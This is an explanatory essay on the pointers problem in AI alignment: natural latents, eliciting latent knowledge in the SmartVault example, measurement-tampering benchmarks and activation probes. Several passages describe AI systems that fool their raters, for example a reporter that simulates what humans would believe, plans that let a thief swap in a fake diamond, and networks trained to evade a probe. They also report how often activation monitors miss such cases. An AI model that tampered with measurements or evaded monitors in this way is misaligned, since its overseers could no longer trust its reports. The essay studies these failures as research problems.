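When an agent replaces its world model, it has to carry its goal over from the old model to the new one. Its designers face a similar task before they switch it on, because "diamond" is a concept in their own picture of the world and the agent's will be different. The alignment researcher John Wentworth calls this the *pointers problem*, a name he took from posts by Abram Demski. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) called it the main conceptual barrier to alignment.

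He argued that what people want is a function of latent variables in their own world models. People cared about trees and neighbours before anyone knew about quantum fields, so their wishes can't take quantum fields as inputs. Their wishes don't take percepts as inputs either, because someone whose friend went missing ten years ago wants the friend to be alive and happy, even if no news will ever arrive.

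Some of these latent variables may match nothing in the world. Wentworth gives the example of a person who wants ghosts to be happy. The person doesn't just want to believe the ghosts are happy, but if there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do for that person.

The AI then has two bad options. It can plan with the person's model, and its predictions will be wrong wherever that model is wrong. Or it can plan with its own, better model, which may not contain the things the person wants.

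Asking people doesn't remove the difficulty. If an AI has them rank possible worlds from pictures, they will rank a world lower for a genocide only if they notice it in the pictures, so the AI may learn to favour worlds where mass killings stay out of the news. If the AI describes its plans instead, people have to predict what each plan would do, and some plans involve things missing from their model of the world, as genetic engineering would have been for people in the Middle Ages.

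Watching what people choose isn't enough either. They may value the happiness of strangers whom their choices will never affect, so their choices can't reveal it. Choices that do affect what people value can be explained in several ways. Someone who always picks the best option for one goal behaves exactly like someone who always picks the worst option for the opposite goal. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (Demski, 2021) cites a result by Stuart Armstrong that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve this.

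People also never work out the full value of a world, because they can choose between two plans by looking only at the differences. If N is the total amount of diamond in a thousand vaults and both plans affect only vault 3, an agent can compare the plans without thinking about the other 999. A goal can therefore cover things the agent never considers, and an observer can't expect to find the total stored anywhere in the agent's mind.

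### Whether a counterpart exists and how to point to it

Wentworth asked when a latent variable corresponds to anything in the world or in another model, and what it corresponds to. A variable for ghosts probably has no counterpart, but one for trees probably does, because even an alien with a very different model could notice that examining one tree tells it something about others.

One objection was that a highly intelligent AI will understand English, so its model must contain a counterpart to what people mean by "diamond", and the word is enough to pick it out. Wentworth replied that the designers also need a way to use that counterpart in the AI's training. Suppose they train an AI to maximise how often a person presses a button, and the person promises to press it in return for a fusion power generator design. The AI may know exactly what the person has in mind and still supply a design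 whose side effects the person won't notice until after pressing the button.

The critic thought this was a separate problem of motivation. A person could explain human happiness to an alien until both meant the same thing by it, and the alien might still not care about it. Wentworth agreed that getting an AI to follow a specification is a separate problem, but he counted writing a usable specification as part of the pointers problem.

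Language models have since made the objection stronger. If someone asks a robot controlled by such a model to pass the butter, it usually passes the butter the speaker meant. This is good evidence that the model has some counterpart for ordinary words in ordinary situations. It is weaker evidence about unusual situations, and a diamond maximiser would create many of those. An AI's most useful concept of a fusion generator, for instance, might leave out the safety features that people take for granted.

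### Whether people should want a translation

Demski thought readers of Wentworth's post were confusing several problems with one another. One is that people can't evaluate whole worlds, and another is that their behaviour doesn't determine their values. Designers also can give an AI only a short pointer to those values, not the values themselves, and an AI that is still learning them may manipulate people into having values that are easier to satisfy. Demski thought Wentworth was mainly writing about a further problem, that an AI may describe the world in different terms from the ones people use even if it has learned their values exactly.

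His example is depression. Many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another, though people talk about it as one hidden condition that causes many symptoms. Suppose an AI models the links between these problems in detail but has no variable for depression as a whole, which is what people asked it to remove. It should be able to help better than people can, but it loses that advantage if it adopts the human model. If its goal instead becomes "convince people that depression has been cured", it will deceive them.

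Wentworth had suggested treating the two models as languages and looking for the most faithful translation. Demski had two doubts about this. First, there may be no good translation, and the AI should then recognise the failure instead of using the least bad one. De Blanc's map between models, for example, returns an answer even when no good translation exists. Second, the people the AI is helping have no particular reason to want a translation. They want the AI's estimates to be accurate about the things they care about, and they can believe that the AI estimates these things better than they do.

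A buyer who can't tell diamond from glass might trust a laboratory in this way, wanting its verdict to be correct even if it contradicts the buyer's own guess. If the laboratory were paid for agreeing with the guess, it could earn its fee by misleading the buyer. Demski's standard avoids that incentive, but it relies on people to judge what counts as tracking the truth, and they may judge badly.

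A review of Wentworth's post called the problem important but not very new, because de Blanc had described something similar for a single agent that changes its model. The review also objected that people learn, so their beliefs are better described as a range of hypotheses than as one fixed model, and their goal has to apply to each hypothesis. For example, someone who thinks there is a small chance that ghosts don't exist may already know what they would want in that case.

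Demski had considered this reply. He imagined a society that values honesty, hard work and not killing relatives because they keep its ancestors' ghosts happy. A member who learned that there are no ghosts might keep all these values, drop them all, or try to work out which are worth keeping. The AI might predict the person's reaction perfectly, but the person might distrust that reaction and want time to think. One commenter found the case contrived because most of a person's values don't depend on a single belief.

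According to both the review and Demski, an AI should take on people's beliefs as well as their goals. Otherwise it could act on a belief that they have no reason to accept, such as that the Moon is made of cheese. The review argued that the AI could still do better than the people it helps because it could have better sensors and more computing power.

### Models with the same predictions

A general obstacle to matching concepts is that two models with completely different internal structures can make exactly the same testable predictions, like the programs that predict the same webcam images of a vault. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) credit the philosopher W. V. O. Quine with making this *indeterminacy* widely known.

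People usually need only one to five labelled examples to learn a concept such as "dog" from one another. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* calculates how many they would need if the concept could be any arbitrary rule for sorting images. A one-megabyte image has 8,000,000 bits, so there are 2^8,000,000 possible images, and a rule for "dog" must classify each one as a dog or not. Picking out one arbitrary rule would take about 2^8,000,000 labelled examples. People must therefore do nearly all of this learning without labels, by noticing patterns that other people notice too.

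### The natural latents theorem

Wentworth and Lorell asked when such a match is guaranteed. In their setup, two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a model of the same two observables, X₁ and X₂, which are distinct from the target quantity X. Both models give the same probability to every combination of the observables' values, but Alice explains the observables with a latent variable Λᴬ and Bob with a latent variable Λᴮ.

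Each latent has to satisfy *mediation*, which means that the observables are independent once the latent is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The latent then accounts for everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common. A latent satisfies *redundancy* if either observable is enough to work it out:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A *natural latent* satisfies both conditions. Suppose someone draws random green and purple lines, copies only the green ones onto a second sheet, and adds new random purple lines to it. The green lines are a natural latent for the two pictures. Each picture contains all of them, and once you know them, the purple lines in one picture give you no information about the other picture.

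By the theorem, Alice can guarantee that her latent Λᴬ is a function of Bob's latent Λᴮ, whatever mediating latent Bob uses, if and only if Λᴬ is natural. Anyone who knew the value of Λᴮ could then in principle work out the value of Λᴬ.

Alice needs redundancy because Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent. He is allowed to, because once X₁ is known it can't vary with X₂. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁. Bob could equally use X₂, so her latent must also be a function of X₂.

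Now suppose that Alice's latent is redundant, and fix the value of Bob's. X₁ and X₂ are then independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But f₁(X₁) always equals f₂(X₂), and two equal quantities can be independent only if they are constant. Alice's latent is therefore constant once Bob's is fixed.

The argument uses mediation for Bob's latent but only redundancy for Alice's. Her latent must also mediate to capture everything the observables share. Otherwise she could choose a constant, which is a function of any variable but carries no information.

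Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version for conditions that hold only approximately. They measure the errors using *entropy*, the average uncertainty about a variable, measured in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a result that is already known has 0.

In their worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. The bias mediates between the two batches exactly. The majority side is approximately redundant, because it is usually the same in both batches. Someone who has seen only the second batch is uncertain about the first batch's majority by 0.058 bits on average. The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the majority to within twice that, about 0.12 bits. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about three percentage points of even, which make up roughly 6%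 of the possibilities.

The majority doesn't mediate between the batches, since a coin that mostly lands heads might do so 55% or 95% of the time. The bias is closer to a natural latent, because both batches give nearly the same estimate of it.

Temperature is approximately a natural latent for a gas that has settled in a closed container. Let X₁ and X₂ be the positions and velocities of the molecules in two well-separated parts of the gas. Either part gives a precise estimate of the temperature, and the remaining details of the two parts are nearly independent. This is encouraging for de Blanc's agent, whose goal was to keep a region at a certain temperature. A quantum model that predicts the same measurements and explains what the two parts share must determine the temperature, even if none of its variables has that name.

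The result applies only while the gas stays a gas. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* points out that the natural latents change if the gas cools into a solid. One piece of a rigid solid also reveals the position and orientation of the rest, so temperature and pressure no longer capture all the information the pieces share.

### The kind of crystal and the amount of it

For diamond, the test gives different results for the kind of crystal and the amount. Suppose someone breaks a stone in two, and let X₁ and X₂ be everything a laboratory could measure about each fragment. Either set of measurements is enough to tell whether the stone was diamond, so the kind passes the redundancy test. Any model that makes the same predictions and explains what the fragments share must determine the kind, whatever terms it uses. The kind alone doesn't mediate between the fragments, because they also share impurities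 and perhaps a colour. A natural latent for the pair would have to include those as well as the kind.

The total amount fails the same test, because weighing one fragment doesn't reveal the weight of the other. Suppose a vault has two shelves, and a supplier has filled both with diamond or both with glass. Each shelf holds a whole number of kilograms from 1 to 8, with every number equally likely and the two amounts independent. Looking at one shelf shows whether the vault holds diamond but leaves eight possible totals, or 3 bits of uncertainty. A system could explain everything the shelves have in common with a single yes-or-no variable, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it has a variable for the total.

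Designers could find the total by weighing the diamond in each region and adding up the results, but "diamond" would have to mean the same thing in every region. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* starts from a similar question about colour. Redness may be a natural latent for the parts of a marker pen and for the parts of a car, but what makes it the same redness? The post proves a theorem motivated by this question, but leaves the connection between the theorem and the question for later.

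They could also divide the observations by time. If X₁ is the complete state of the vault on Monday and X₂ its complete state on Friday, and nobody opens the vault in between, either state reveals the total, so the total now passes. But a diamond maximiser acts to change the total, so Monday's state would no longer reveal Friday's total. Both models would need a latent that is natural given the agent's actions.

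Passing the test doesn't settle what counts as X. A laboratory can distinguish a fragment of lonsdaleite from one of ordinary diamond, so both models will contain the difference, but the theorem doesn't determine whether the designers should count lonsdaleite as diamond.

The result also depends on what the observables are. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are photographs of the stone from two sides, and 10% of the stones that look like diamond are fakes that no photograph can expose. Even with both photographs, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain about the kind of crystal, so the kind of crystal fails the redundancy test, while "looks like diamond" passes. Similarly, a commenter on *Natural Latents: The Concepts* suggested that "good" and "seems good but is bad" may both be natural concepts. The commenter expected designers to find it easy to separate real diamond from its imitations, but much harder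 to do the same for human values.

### What the theorem assumes

Alice and Bob need to agree only about X₁ and X₂. They can learn from different sources and disagree about everything else, so a system that knows better physics could still agree with its designers about two fragments of a stone. Such agreement is most likely for familiar objects and less likely for the new materials that a diamond maximiser might invent, where the designers would most need a reliable translation.

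The guarantee still holds when there are small errors in mediation and redundancy, but it can fail if the agents' predictions differ. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives an example in which X₁ is a million-bit message sent into a cable and X₂ is what comes out. One agent is almost certain that the cable works, so that X₂ is a copy of X₁, but gives a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ to its being broken, in which case X₂ is random. The other agent is almost certain that the cable is broken and gives a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ to its working.

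The two sets of predictions are only about 50 bits apart by KL divergence, the measure that de Blanc used, but the two agents have natural latents that differ by a million bits. The whole message is a natural latent for the first agent, to within about a billionth of a bit. The second agent expects the input and output to have almost nothing in common, so an empty latent is natural for it.

The case may be too extreme to worry designers much. Each agent gives odds of about a quadrillion to one against what the other believes, and one reader doubted that people and AI systems with similar experience would disagree like this. A later addition to the post gives a bound that holds for latents built by one method, but the bound weakens as the number of observables grows.

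Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide the world into observables. You can't tell from a single carbon atom what crystal it came from, so the kind of crystal would fail the redundancy test if each observable were one atom. It passes if each observable is a larger fragment. Parts that touch may affect each other directly, so it is usually best to choose a few large parts that are some distance apart.

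Some divisions have no natural latent, for example when the observables are three single flips of a biased coin. A natural latent would have to be readable from the first flip alone, so it could contain no more than that flip's result. But that result can't be read from the other two flips.

The largest gap for designers may be that the theorem guarantees a function from Bob's latent to Alice's but doesn't identify the function or show how hard it is to compute. Bob's latent could be an encrypted copy of X₁. It would mediate, and it would determine the kind of crystal, but nobody could read the kind from it without the key. So the theorem can show that a counterpart exists, but designers still have to find it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

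Everyday concepts also need more than one natural latent. A single dog can't show that dogs usually have four legs, because it may have three. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* therefore uses two large random groups of dogs as the observables, but choosing the groups seems to require knowing what a dog is. The proposed solution is to guess which animals belong together, work out their typical properties, use these to improve the guess, and repeat until the groups stop changing. A commenter objected that someone still has to choose which properties to compare, and that people choose fur and barking because they already know about dogs.

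*Why Care About Natural Latents?* acknowledges that concepts like "car" and "tree" will need more complicated structures built from natural latents. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticises the existing examples and how loosely the literature ties them to the mathematics. *The Plan*, a progress report for 2025, still describes natural latents as a major foothold, although the main focus of the work had shifted that year.

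### Evidence that concepts converge

The theorem gives conditions that guarantee a match, but models may also match in practice without that guarantee. Wentworth and Lorell think a large degree of convergence is the default. For people, their evidence is that language works at all. For neural networks, they point to internal structures that people can interpret and to engineers' success in combining parts of different networks. They also cite *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) as a sign that modern networks largely converge on common internal representations.

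The fact that language models can be merged may not show that independently trained networks have much in common, because engineers often merge models that started as copies of the same model. Networks that learn from human writing may also pick up human concepts from the text, which already divides the world into dogs, cars and diamonds. A system that learned mainly from its own experiments would be less likely to divide the world the same way.

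Convergence may also be less likely for things that people group by use. One commenter on this research doubted that "chair" is a natural concept, because rocking chairs, stools and aeroplane seats have little in common except that one person can sit on them. Wire and plastic paperclips likewise share a purpose but not a material or a shape, whereas every fragment of diamond has the same crystal structure. A diamond maximiser may therefore be easier to specify than a paperclip maximiser.

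A network that contains a human concept may not store it in one place. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) tested methods that split a network's internal activity into separate features. Most features responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. Changing one feature often affected several concepts, even under idealised conditions. This suggests that designers may not find a single "diamond" variable inside a network for the counting rule to use. The study doesn't show whether different networks share concepts.

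## Learning X from labelled examples and reading it from a network

Designers who can't write down how a network's variables relate to diamond can instead train a detector on labelled images. They don't have to define carbon, but any set of labels fits more than one concept, so the detector may learn one they didn't intend.

In Yudkowsky's strawberry example, the teacher uses the label to mean that a strawberry caused the webcam image, but the AI could conclude that the pattern of pixels is itself a strawberry. If only real strawberries produced such images during training, both concepts fit every label. An AI that learned to identify strawberries with the pixel pattern could satisfy its goal with a picture of one.

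The teacher could show the AI printed pictures of strawberries and label them "not a strawberry". The AI might then learn a narrower pattern that excludes those prints, but a better print or a wax fruit could still match it. Yudkowsky suggested a test for any proposed solution. The program must be able to learn concepts at every level of its causal model, including the pixels, and to fake its own input. It passes if it pursues only the real object.

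The forum post *Half-baked idea* proposes a way to steer the AI towards real objects. Suppose a camera shows a room full of animals. The designers describe how the shapes in the video behave, such as moving continuously and at certain speeds. The AI then looks for the world model that contains the most objects with these properties. The world contains far more such objects than ever appear on the screen, so the search should favour a model of animals over a model of pixels. The author admits that without a limit on the model's complexity, an AI could fill any model with any number of objects, and doesn't know what the limit should be. A commenter added that the search might settle on cells or atoms instead of animals.

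### The dispute over smiling faces

In 2001, Hibbard proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this learned recognition into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values, so that human happiness would reward those machines. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than any human and would not mistake a molecular picture for a happy person.

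Yudkowsky answered in *Magical Categories* (2008). He agreed that a machine could easily tell a molecular smiley from a human face, but thought this left open whether the machine would classify the smiley as a smile. Suppose the training data contain smiles, frowns, cats, a boat and a car. A rule that includes molecular smileys and a rule that excludes them can both fit all the labels. Which rule a machine learns depends on its *inductive bias*, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some rules over others that fit the data equally well.

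People reject the smiley because they know what the machine is for. Someone sorting paintings would say that the *Mona Lisa* is smiling, although she is only paint. Yudkowsky argued that people overlook how much their purposes contribute to a concept, and therefore underestimate how hard the concept is to teach from examples. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece, for example, would not teach a machine whether it is murder to switch off the life support of a patient with severe brain damage. Nobody in ancient Greece had to consider the question, so the answer did not affect the labels.

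Testing the machine on new examples may not reveal the mistake. Yudkowsky retold a story, which may not be true, about a neural network meant to spot camouflaged tanks for the US Army. Its developers trained it on 100 photographs, half of them with tanks, and it then classified another 100 correctly. But in the Army's own tests it did no better than chance. In both sets of the developers' photographs, all the tanks appeared on cloudy days and all the empty forests on sunny ones. The network had learned to recognise the weather, which was enough to pass the developers' test.

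Yudkowsky also thought that a perfect smile detector would not fix the plan, because a powerful machine could force people's faces into permanent smiles. This is a separate problem, since the detector would be measuring smiles correctly when what the designers wanted was happiness. Hibbard revised his proposal in 2004 so that expressions of human agreement would help define happiness. Yudkowsky replied that the machine might then mass-produce imitations of people agreeing.

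Networks have since learned many complicated concepts from examples. Yudkowsky mocked the idea of making a chess player by training a network on winning and losing games, but networks trained on chess games now play well. A language model can also explain why the molecular smileys are not what people want. So the huge number of rules that fit a set of labels seems weak evidence that a network will learn a strange one.

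Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he never doubted a capable machine would understand what people meant. They argue that giving the right answer doesn't show that a system would act on it, since a model trained to please human raters would give that answer whatever else it pursued. This is reasonable, but it gives up much of the original argument that the boundary of a concept is hard to learn. That original argument is stronger for cases that people would label wrongly.

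### A diamond in a guarded vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) studied such cases through an imaginary building called the SmartVault. The building has so many sensors and mechanical devices for protecting a diamond that no person can operate it well, so an AI operates it. A network called the *predictor* receives a camera's video so far and a sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate predicted videos, a model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search picks the actions whose predicted video the model rates highest.

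Some of the action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, or stop the camera from showing what is in the room. The predicted video would look fine, so the raters would approve it.

To predict the video correctly, though, the predictor must have taken the fake into account somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and his co-authors say that in this sense the network "knows" about the fake. They propose adding a *reporter* that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of training this reporter to answer honestly. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

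ELK is a narrower problem than defining diamond. It covers only plain questions about clear cases, so a reporter doesn't have to classify borderline cases such as diamond dust. The reporter fails only if its answer is clearly wrong and the predictor has the information needed to answer correctly.

The obvious method is to train the reporter on easy cases. People watch a weak AI operate the vault, and they answer the questions whenever they are sure what happened. The designers hope that the reporter will also be honest in cases that people can't follow.

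At least two very different reporters would pass this training. To describe them, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the people both use Bayes nets, models made of linked variables like the ones in Hibbard's examples. The people's net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor's net might have one variable for each point in space, recording what is there.

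The *direct translator* looks up these points and works out which of the human values they correspond to. The *human simulator* takes only the actions and the predicted video and works out what a person who saw them would believe. For the question of whether the diamond is still in the room, they answer as follows:

| What happened | A person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
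| Nobody touched the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber took it in full view | No | No | No |
| A robber left a perfect fake | Yes | No | Yes |

The training data contain no perfect fakes, because people could not label them correctly. Both reporters therefore fit all the labels, and it isn't clear which one training would produce. If it produced the human simulator, the search would again favour plans that fool people.

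Mistakes in the labels make this worse. If people mislabel 20 cases out of 10,000, the human simulator can copy the mistakes and match all 10,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only 9,980. Most of the ELK report sets this problem aside by assuming that every label is correct.

The natural latents theorem could guarantee that the predictor's variables determine the human ones, so that a direct translator exists, but it would not guarantee that training finds that translator.

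### Training strategies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues looked for a better method by playing a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" describes a possible case where it would produce a dishonest reporter. One plausible case defeats a strategy, even if it is unlikely. They used this strict standard because a method that relies on people keeping up with an AI might stop working soon after the AI overtakes them, leaving little time to find another.

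One strategy is to get labels from someone who knows more than the raters. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to mislead the observers, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator uses number 9, while the observers check numbers 12, 17 and 90 and find nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observers gets the answer wrong, so training pushes it away from imitating them.

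The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a much more careful observer, who checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter does as well as the direct translator on every case the operator can create, but it still misses a plan that depends on physics no human knows.

The builder could then use AI assistants to teach people the missing physics. This helps only if the assistants can keep up with the predictor. Training can give a network useful knowledge without producing any explanation, and producing one may take far more computing power. For example, training a network to predict how a protein folds might take much less computation than training one that can also explain why. With limited computing power, the predictor might always know things that the people and their assistants don't. A reporter that simulated those better-informed people would then fit every label and still miss some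 thefts.

Other strategies keep the same labels but penalise some feature of the human simulator, such as its complexity. The human simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning, while the direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary. Suppose the human model takes 10 million bits to describe, however large the predictor becomes. If the predictor represents the world as familiar objects, the dictionary might take 1 million bits, and the penalty would favour the direct translator. But if the predictor represents everything as quantum fields, the dictionary has to connect fields to atoms, atoms to molecules, and molecules to diamonds. That might take 20 million bits, and the penalty would favour the human simulator.

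A penalty on computing time might favour the direct translator, which can reuse conclusions that the predictor has already reached, whereas the human simulator has to work out afresh what a person would believe. But a similar objection applies, because if the predictor had 10 trillion variables, looking up the relevant ones might take longer than simulating a person. Christiano and colleagues considered this strategy more promising than the others they had examined so far. Designers might find training cases in which working out a person's beliefs was so slow that the direct translator would be faster, although nobody had shown how to construct them.

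Another proposal was to reward reporters that answer from the early stages of the predictor's calculation. The predictor can compute that a robber has taken the diamond before it computes what the camera will show for the rest of the day. The human simulator seems to need the whole video, because a clue to the theft might appear at the end.

But sometimes what people will believe is settled before what will happen. For example, a robber might make sure that the camera will show a diamond whatever happens, and only then decide whether to steal it. A reporter can save time by answering yes as soon as it can show either that the diamond will be safe or that people will believe it is. This reporter would answer yes before the robber had decided.

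These counterexamples don't show that a real network would learn a dishonest reporter. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that a trained network would reason much more messily than a Bayes net, but they doubted that this would make honesty easier to train. In 2021 they were optimistic and hoped for significant progress within a year, though they were unsure whether matching the two models was 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

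### The measurement-tampering benchmarks of 2023

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the vault example into a test for language models, made up of four text datasets. Each example describes a situation and includes several yes-or-no measurements of the outcome that matters. The methods being tested don't have access to the true outcome.

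Each dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted part, where the measurements are sometimes all positive even though the outcome is bad. Roger and colleagues call such a case a *fake positive*. In a *real positive*, the measurements are all positive and the outcome is good. The task is to tell real positives from fake positives in the untrusted part without seeing any of its true labels.

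| Dataset | Hidden truth | Measurements | Trusted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether a short program leaves a diamond object in a list | Three checks on the list | Programs with simple actions |
| Generated stories | Whether an AI in a story reaches its profit target | Three audits | Simply written stories |
| Text properties | Whether a text meets a condition that triggers three kinds of edit | Three features of the edited text | Texts with a limited set of conditions |
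| Function correctness | Whether a program does what its description asks | Five to ten test cases | Programs of at most four lines |

Each version of the diamond dataset has 5,000 trusted training examples and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted examples, 40% are real positives and 10% are fake positives, so one in five of the untrusted programs that pass all three checks is fake.

Roger and colleagues first trained language models to predict the measurements. The models had between 350 million and 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. They then tried to find the hidden truth with a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a property from a network's internal activations.

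The difficulty is that the activations also contain the prediction that all measurements will be positive, which a probe can easily find instead. In the trusted data that prediction always agrees with the truth. Roger and colleagues compared several ways to separate the two:

- Train a model, or only a probe, on the trusted examples, and hope that it generalises to the truth.
- Use the confidence of the model that predicts the measurements, in case it is less sure about fake positives.
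- Train a probe on untrusted cases where the measurements disagree, since disagreement suggests tampering, and use it to look for similar signs in cases where they all agree.
- Train a "dirtiness" probe to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones, in case fake positives look stranger than real ones.
- Remove from the activations the direction that best separates all-positive cases from the rest, then train a probe on what remains.
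- Leave some untrusted examples out when training the model to predict whether all measurements will be positive, so that it has less reason to connect signs of tampering to that prediction.

They scored each method by its *AUROC*, here the probability that the method scores a randomly chosen real positive higher than a randomly chosen fake positive. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. They used a model trained on the true labels as a ceiling.

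Four methods beat the simple baselines on the diamond dataset. Roger and colleagues describe the remaining gap inconsistently, writing in one place that no method comes close to the ceiling and in another that four nearly match it. On the stories, the ceiling was almost perfect, and even the best method, the probe for signs of tampering, did not come near it. Some methods trained on the trusted stories scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rank fake successes above real ones.

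On text properties, the probe for signs of tampering clearly beat the baselines but again fell short of the ceiling. On function correctness, the simple baselines did better than most of the more elaborate methods, and no method closed much of the gap to the ceiling. The models were also worst at predicting individual measurements here, with an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.84 on text properties, 0.92 on the stories and 0.97 on the diamond programs. A model that can't predict a test result probably contains little hidden information about it for a probe to find.

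These results come from models that are small by today's standards, and none of the data came from an AI actually tampering with anything. Roger and colleagues wrote the discrepancies into the diamond programs by hand, and GPT-4 supplied both the audit results and the "truth" for the stories. They considered the diamond dataset the least realistic of the four, so the good scores on it are weak evidence that the methods would work in a real vault.

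### What a probe has found

Researchers now use probes on many concepts. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) describes the usual procedure. A researcher runs a language model on texts labelled by whether a concept is present and records the activations at every layer. The researcher then trains a *linear probe* for each layer. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the concept as present if the total is high enough.

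A high score doesn't prove that the network contained the concept, because the probe may have learned it during its own training. *What are They Thinking?* checks for this by training probes on randomised labels or activations and testing them on the original data. It also compresses the activations to fewer dimensions, and if accuracy barely changes, the network is more likely to have contained the concept already.

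A probe can also score well by memorising words. A probe for diamond might learn only that the word "diamond" goes with the label yes. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) discusses a standard check, in which researchers give each word an arbitrary label and test how well a probe learns these labels. If it does equally well on them, its score on the real labels is evidence only that it can memorise.

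A probe could pass these checks and still leave the problem of the vault unsolved. A language model may represent both "this is diamond" and "people would call this diamond", and a linear probe could detect either one. Both give the same labels wherever people answer correctly, so a randomised control can't show which one the probe detects.

Linear probes can sometimes identify knowledge that a model doesn't state. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) tested models that had each learned to hide one of five concepts. The researchers trained probes on the models' activations to identify the concept under one combination of prompt and training method, then tested them under others. The probes were highly accurate across many combinations, where guessing would have been right 20% of the time. But the researchers could label the training data correctly because they knew which concept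 each model was hiding. The owners of the vault have no such labels for a theft that nobody can detect.

Even a probe that has found the right concept may miss many cases in use. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested monitors that raise an alarm about language models acting as agents. On one dataset, a monitor that used activations together with observable information had an AUROC of 0.957. With its threshold set to allow false alarms in at most 5% of harmless cases, it caught 64% of the cases it should have, and at a limit of 10% it caught 74%. Both results fell short of the 80% that the researchers had set in advance as the minimum for a useful monitor.

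If 100 of 10,000 plans were bad, the monitor would catch 64 of them and miss 36, and it could raise up to 495 false alarms. Reading the activations still helped on 762 new requests from a second dataset, where the monitor caught 71% at the 5% setting, compared with 62% for one that used only observable information.

### Training a network against a probe

Designers could also use a probe's output as a training signal, so that the network learns to behave in ways the probe classifies as good. But the network might instead learn to change its activations so that the probe no longer detects bad behaviour, while its outputs stay as bad as before.

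*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) tested this on offensive language by training language models to be less toxic, using either a probe on the activations or a classifier that judged the finished text. The training followed two standard methods. In *supervised fine-tuning*, a model learns to imitate chosen examples. In *direct preference optimisation*, it learns from pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely and the other less likely.

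With direct preference optimisation, toxicity was easier to detect from the activations after training if the training signal had come from a probe rather than the text classifier. Supervised fine-tuning with a probe had no such advantage. In both cases, a new probe trained on the changed network could again detect toxicity accurately.

This is encouraging because it suggests that training did not scramble or erase the concept in the networks. But a new probe needs new labels. People can recognise a toxic sentence by reading it, so the researchers could always check whether a probe still tracked toxicity. They acknowledge that the more important tests will involve behaviour such as deception, which is harder to detect from the output. With diamond, designers could retrain the probe on stones that a laboratory had examined, but not on cases that had fooled the laboratory.

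The result also affects where designers should put the counting rule. If N is a fixed probe and the network around it keeps learning, the probe may gradually start to measure something else, even if the network still represents diamond well. Replacing the probe from time to time would avoid this, but each replacement would need trustworthy labels and would slightly change the goal.

### Whether a safe method would prove too much

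The forum post *implications of automated ontology identification*, a 2022 response to the ELK report, argues that if someone found a method that could safely extend a few labels to cases people can't judge, the method would be suspiciously powerful.

The paper describes a hypothetical procedure that takes a predictor and correct answers to a set of easy cases, and returns a reporter. The reporter must be safe, meaning it never answers yes when the true answer is no, though it may answer no when the true answer is yes. This rules out answering at random. The reporter must also be useful, meaning it answers yes in at least one case outside the easy set, so it can't just memorise the easy cases and answer no to everything else.

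If a reporter is safe, each new yes must be correct, so the designers can add it to their labels and run the procedure again. If every round adds at least one new yes, repeating the procedure eventually gives the correct answer for every case. Suppose there are 10,000 possible plans, the diamond survives in 4,000 of them, and people can confirm 1,000 of those. The designers will find the other 3,000 in at most 3,000 rounds, and can then answer no to the remaining 6,000 plans.

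This requires the designers to keep finding predictors whose calculations contain the information for another case. The paper assumes they can, and does not prove that the process would converge in general.

They found the conclusion hard to believe because people don't rely on facts alone when they extend their concepts to new cases. At a paragliding event, for example, the organisers distinguished licensed pilots from unlicensed ones. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from abroad without a local licence. The organisers could sensibly classify this pilot in several ways, and they chose based on why they needed the distinction. A reporter that could classify every possible case would have to make similar choices. Yet its training data contained only objective facts, such as whether a diamond was in a room, so they asked where it could have learned people's values. They suspected that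 no such procedure could exist, but had no formal proof.

One reply was that the reporter doesn't need a definite answer to every question. It could output "ambiguous" for a plan that, for example, takes the diamond apart and puts it back together atom by atom. The planner could then choose a plan for which the answer is clearly yes.

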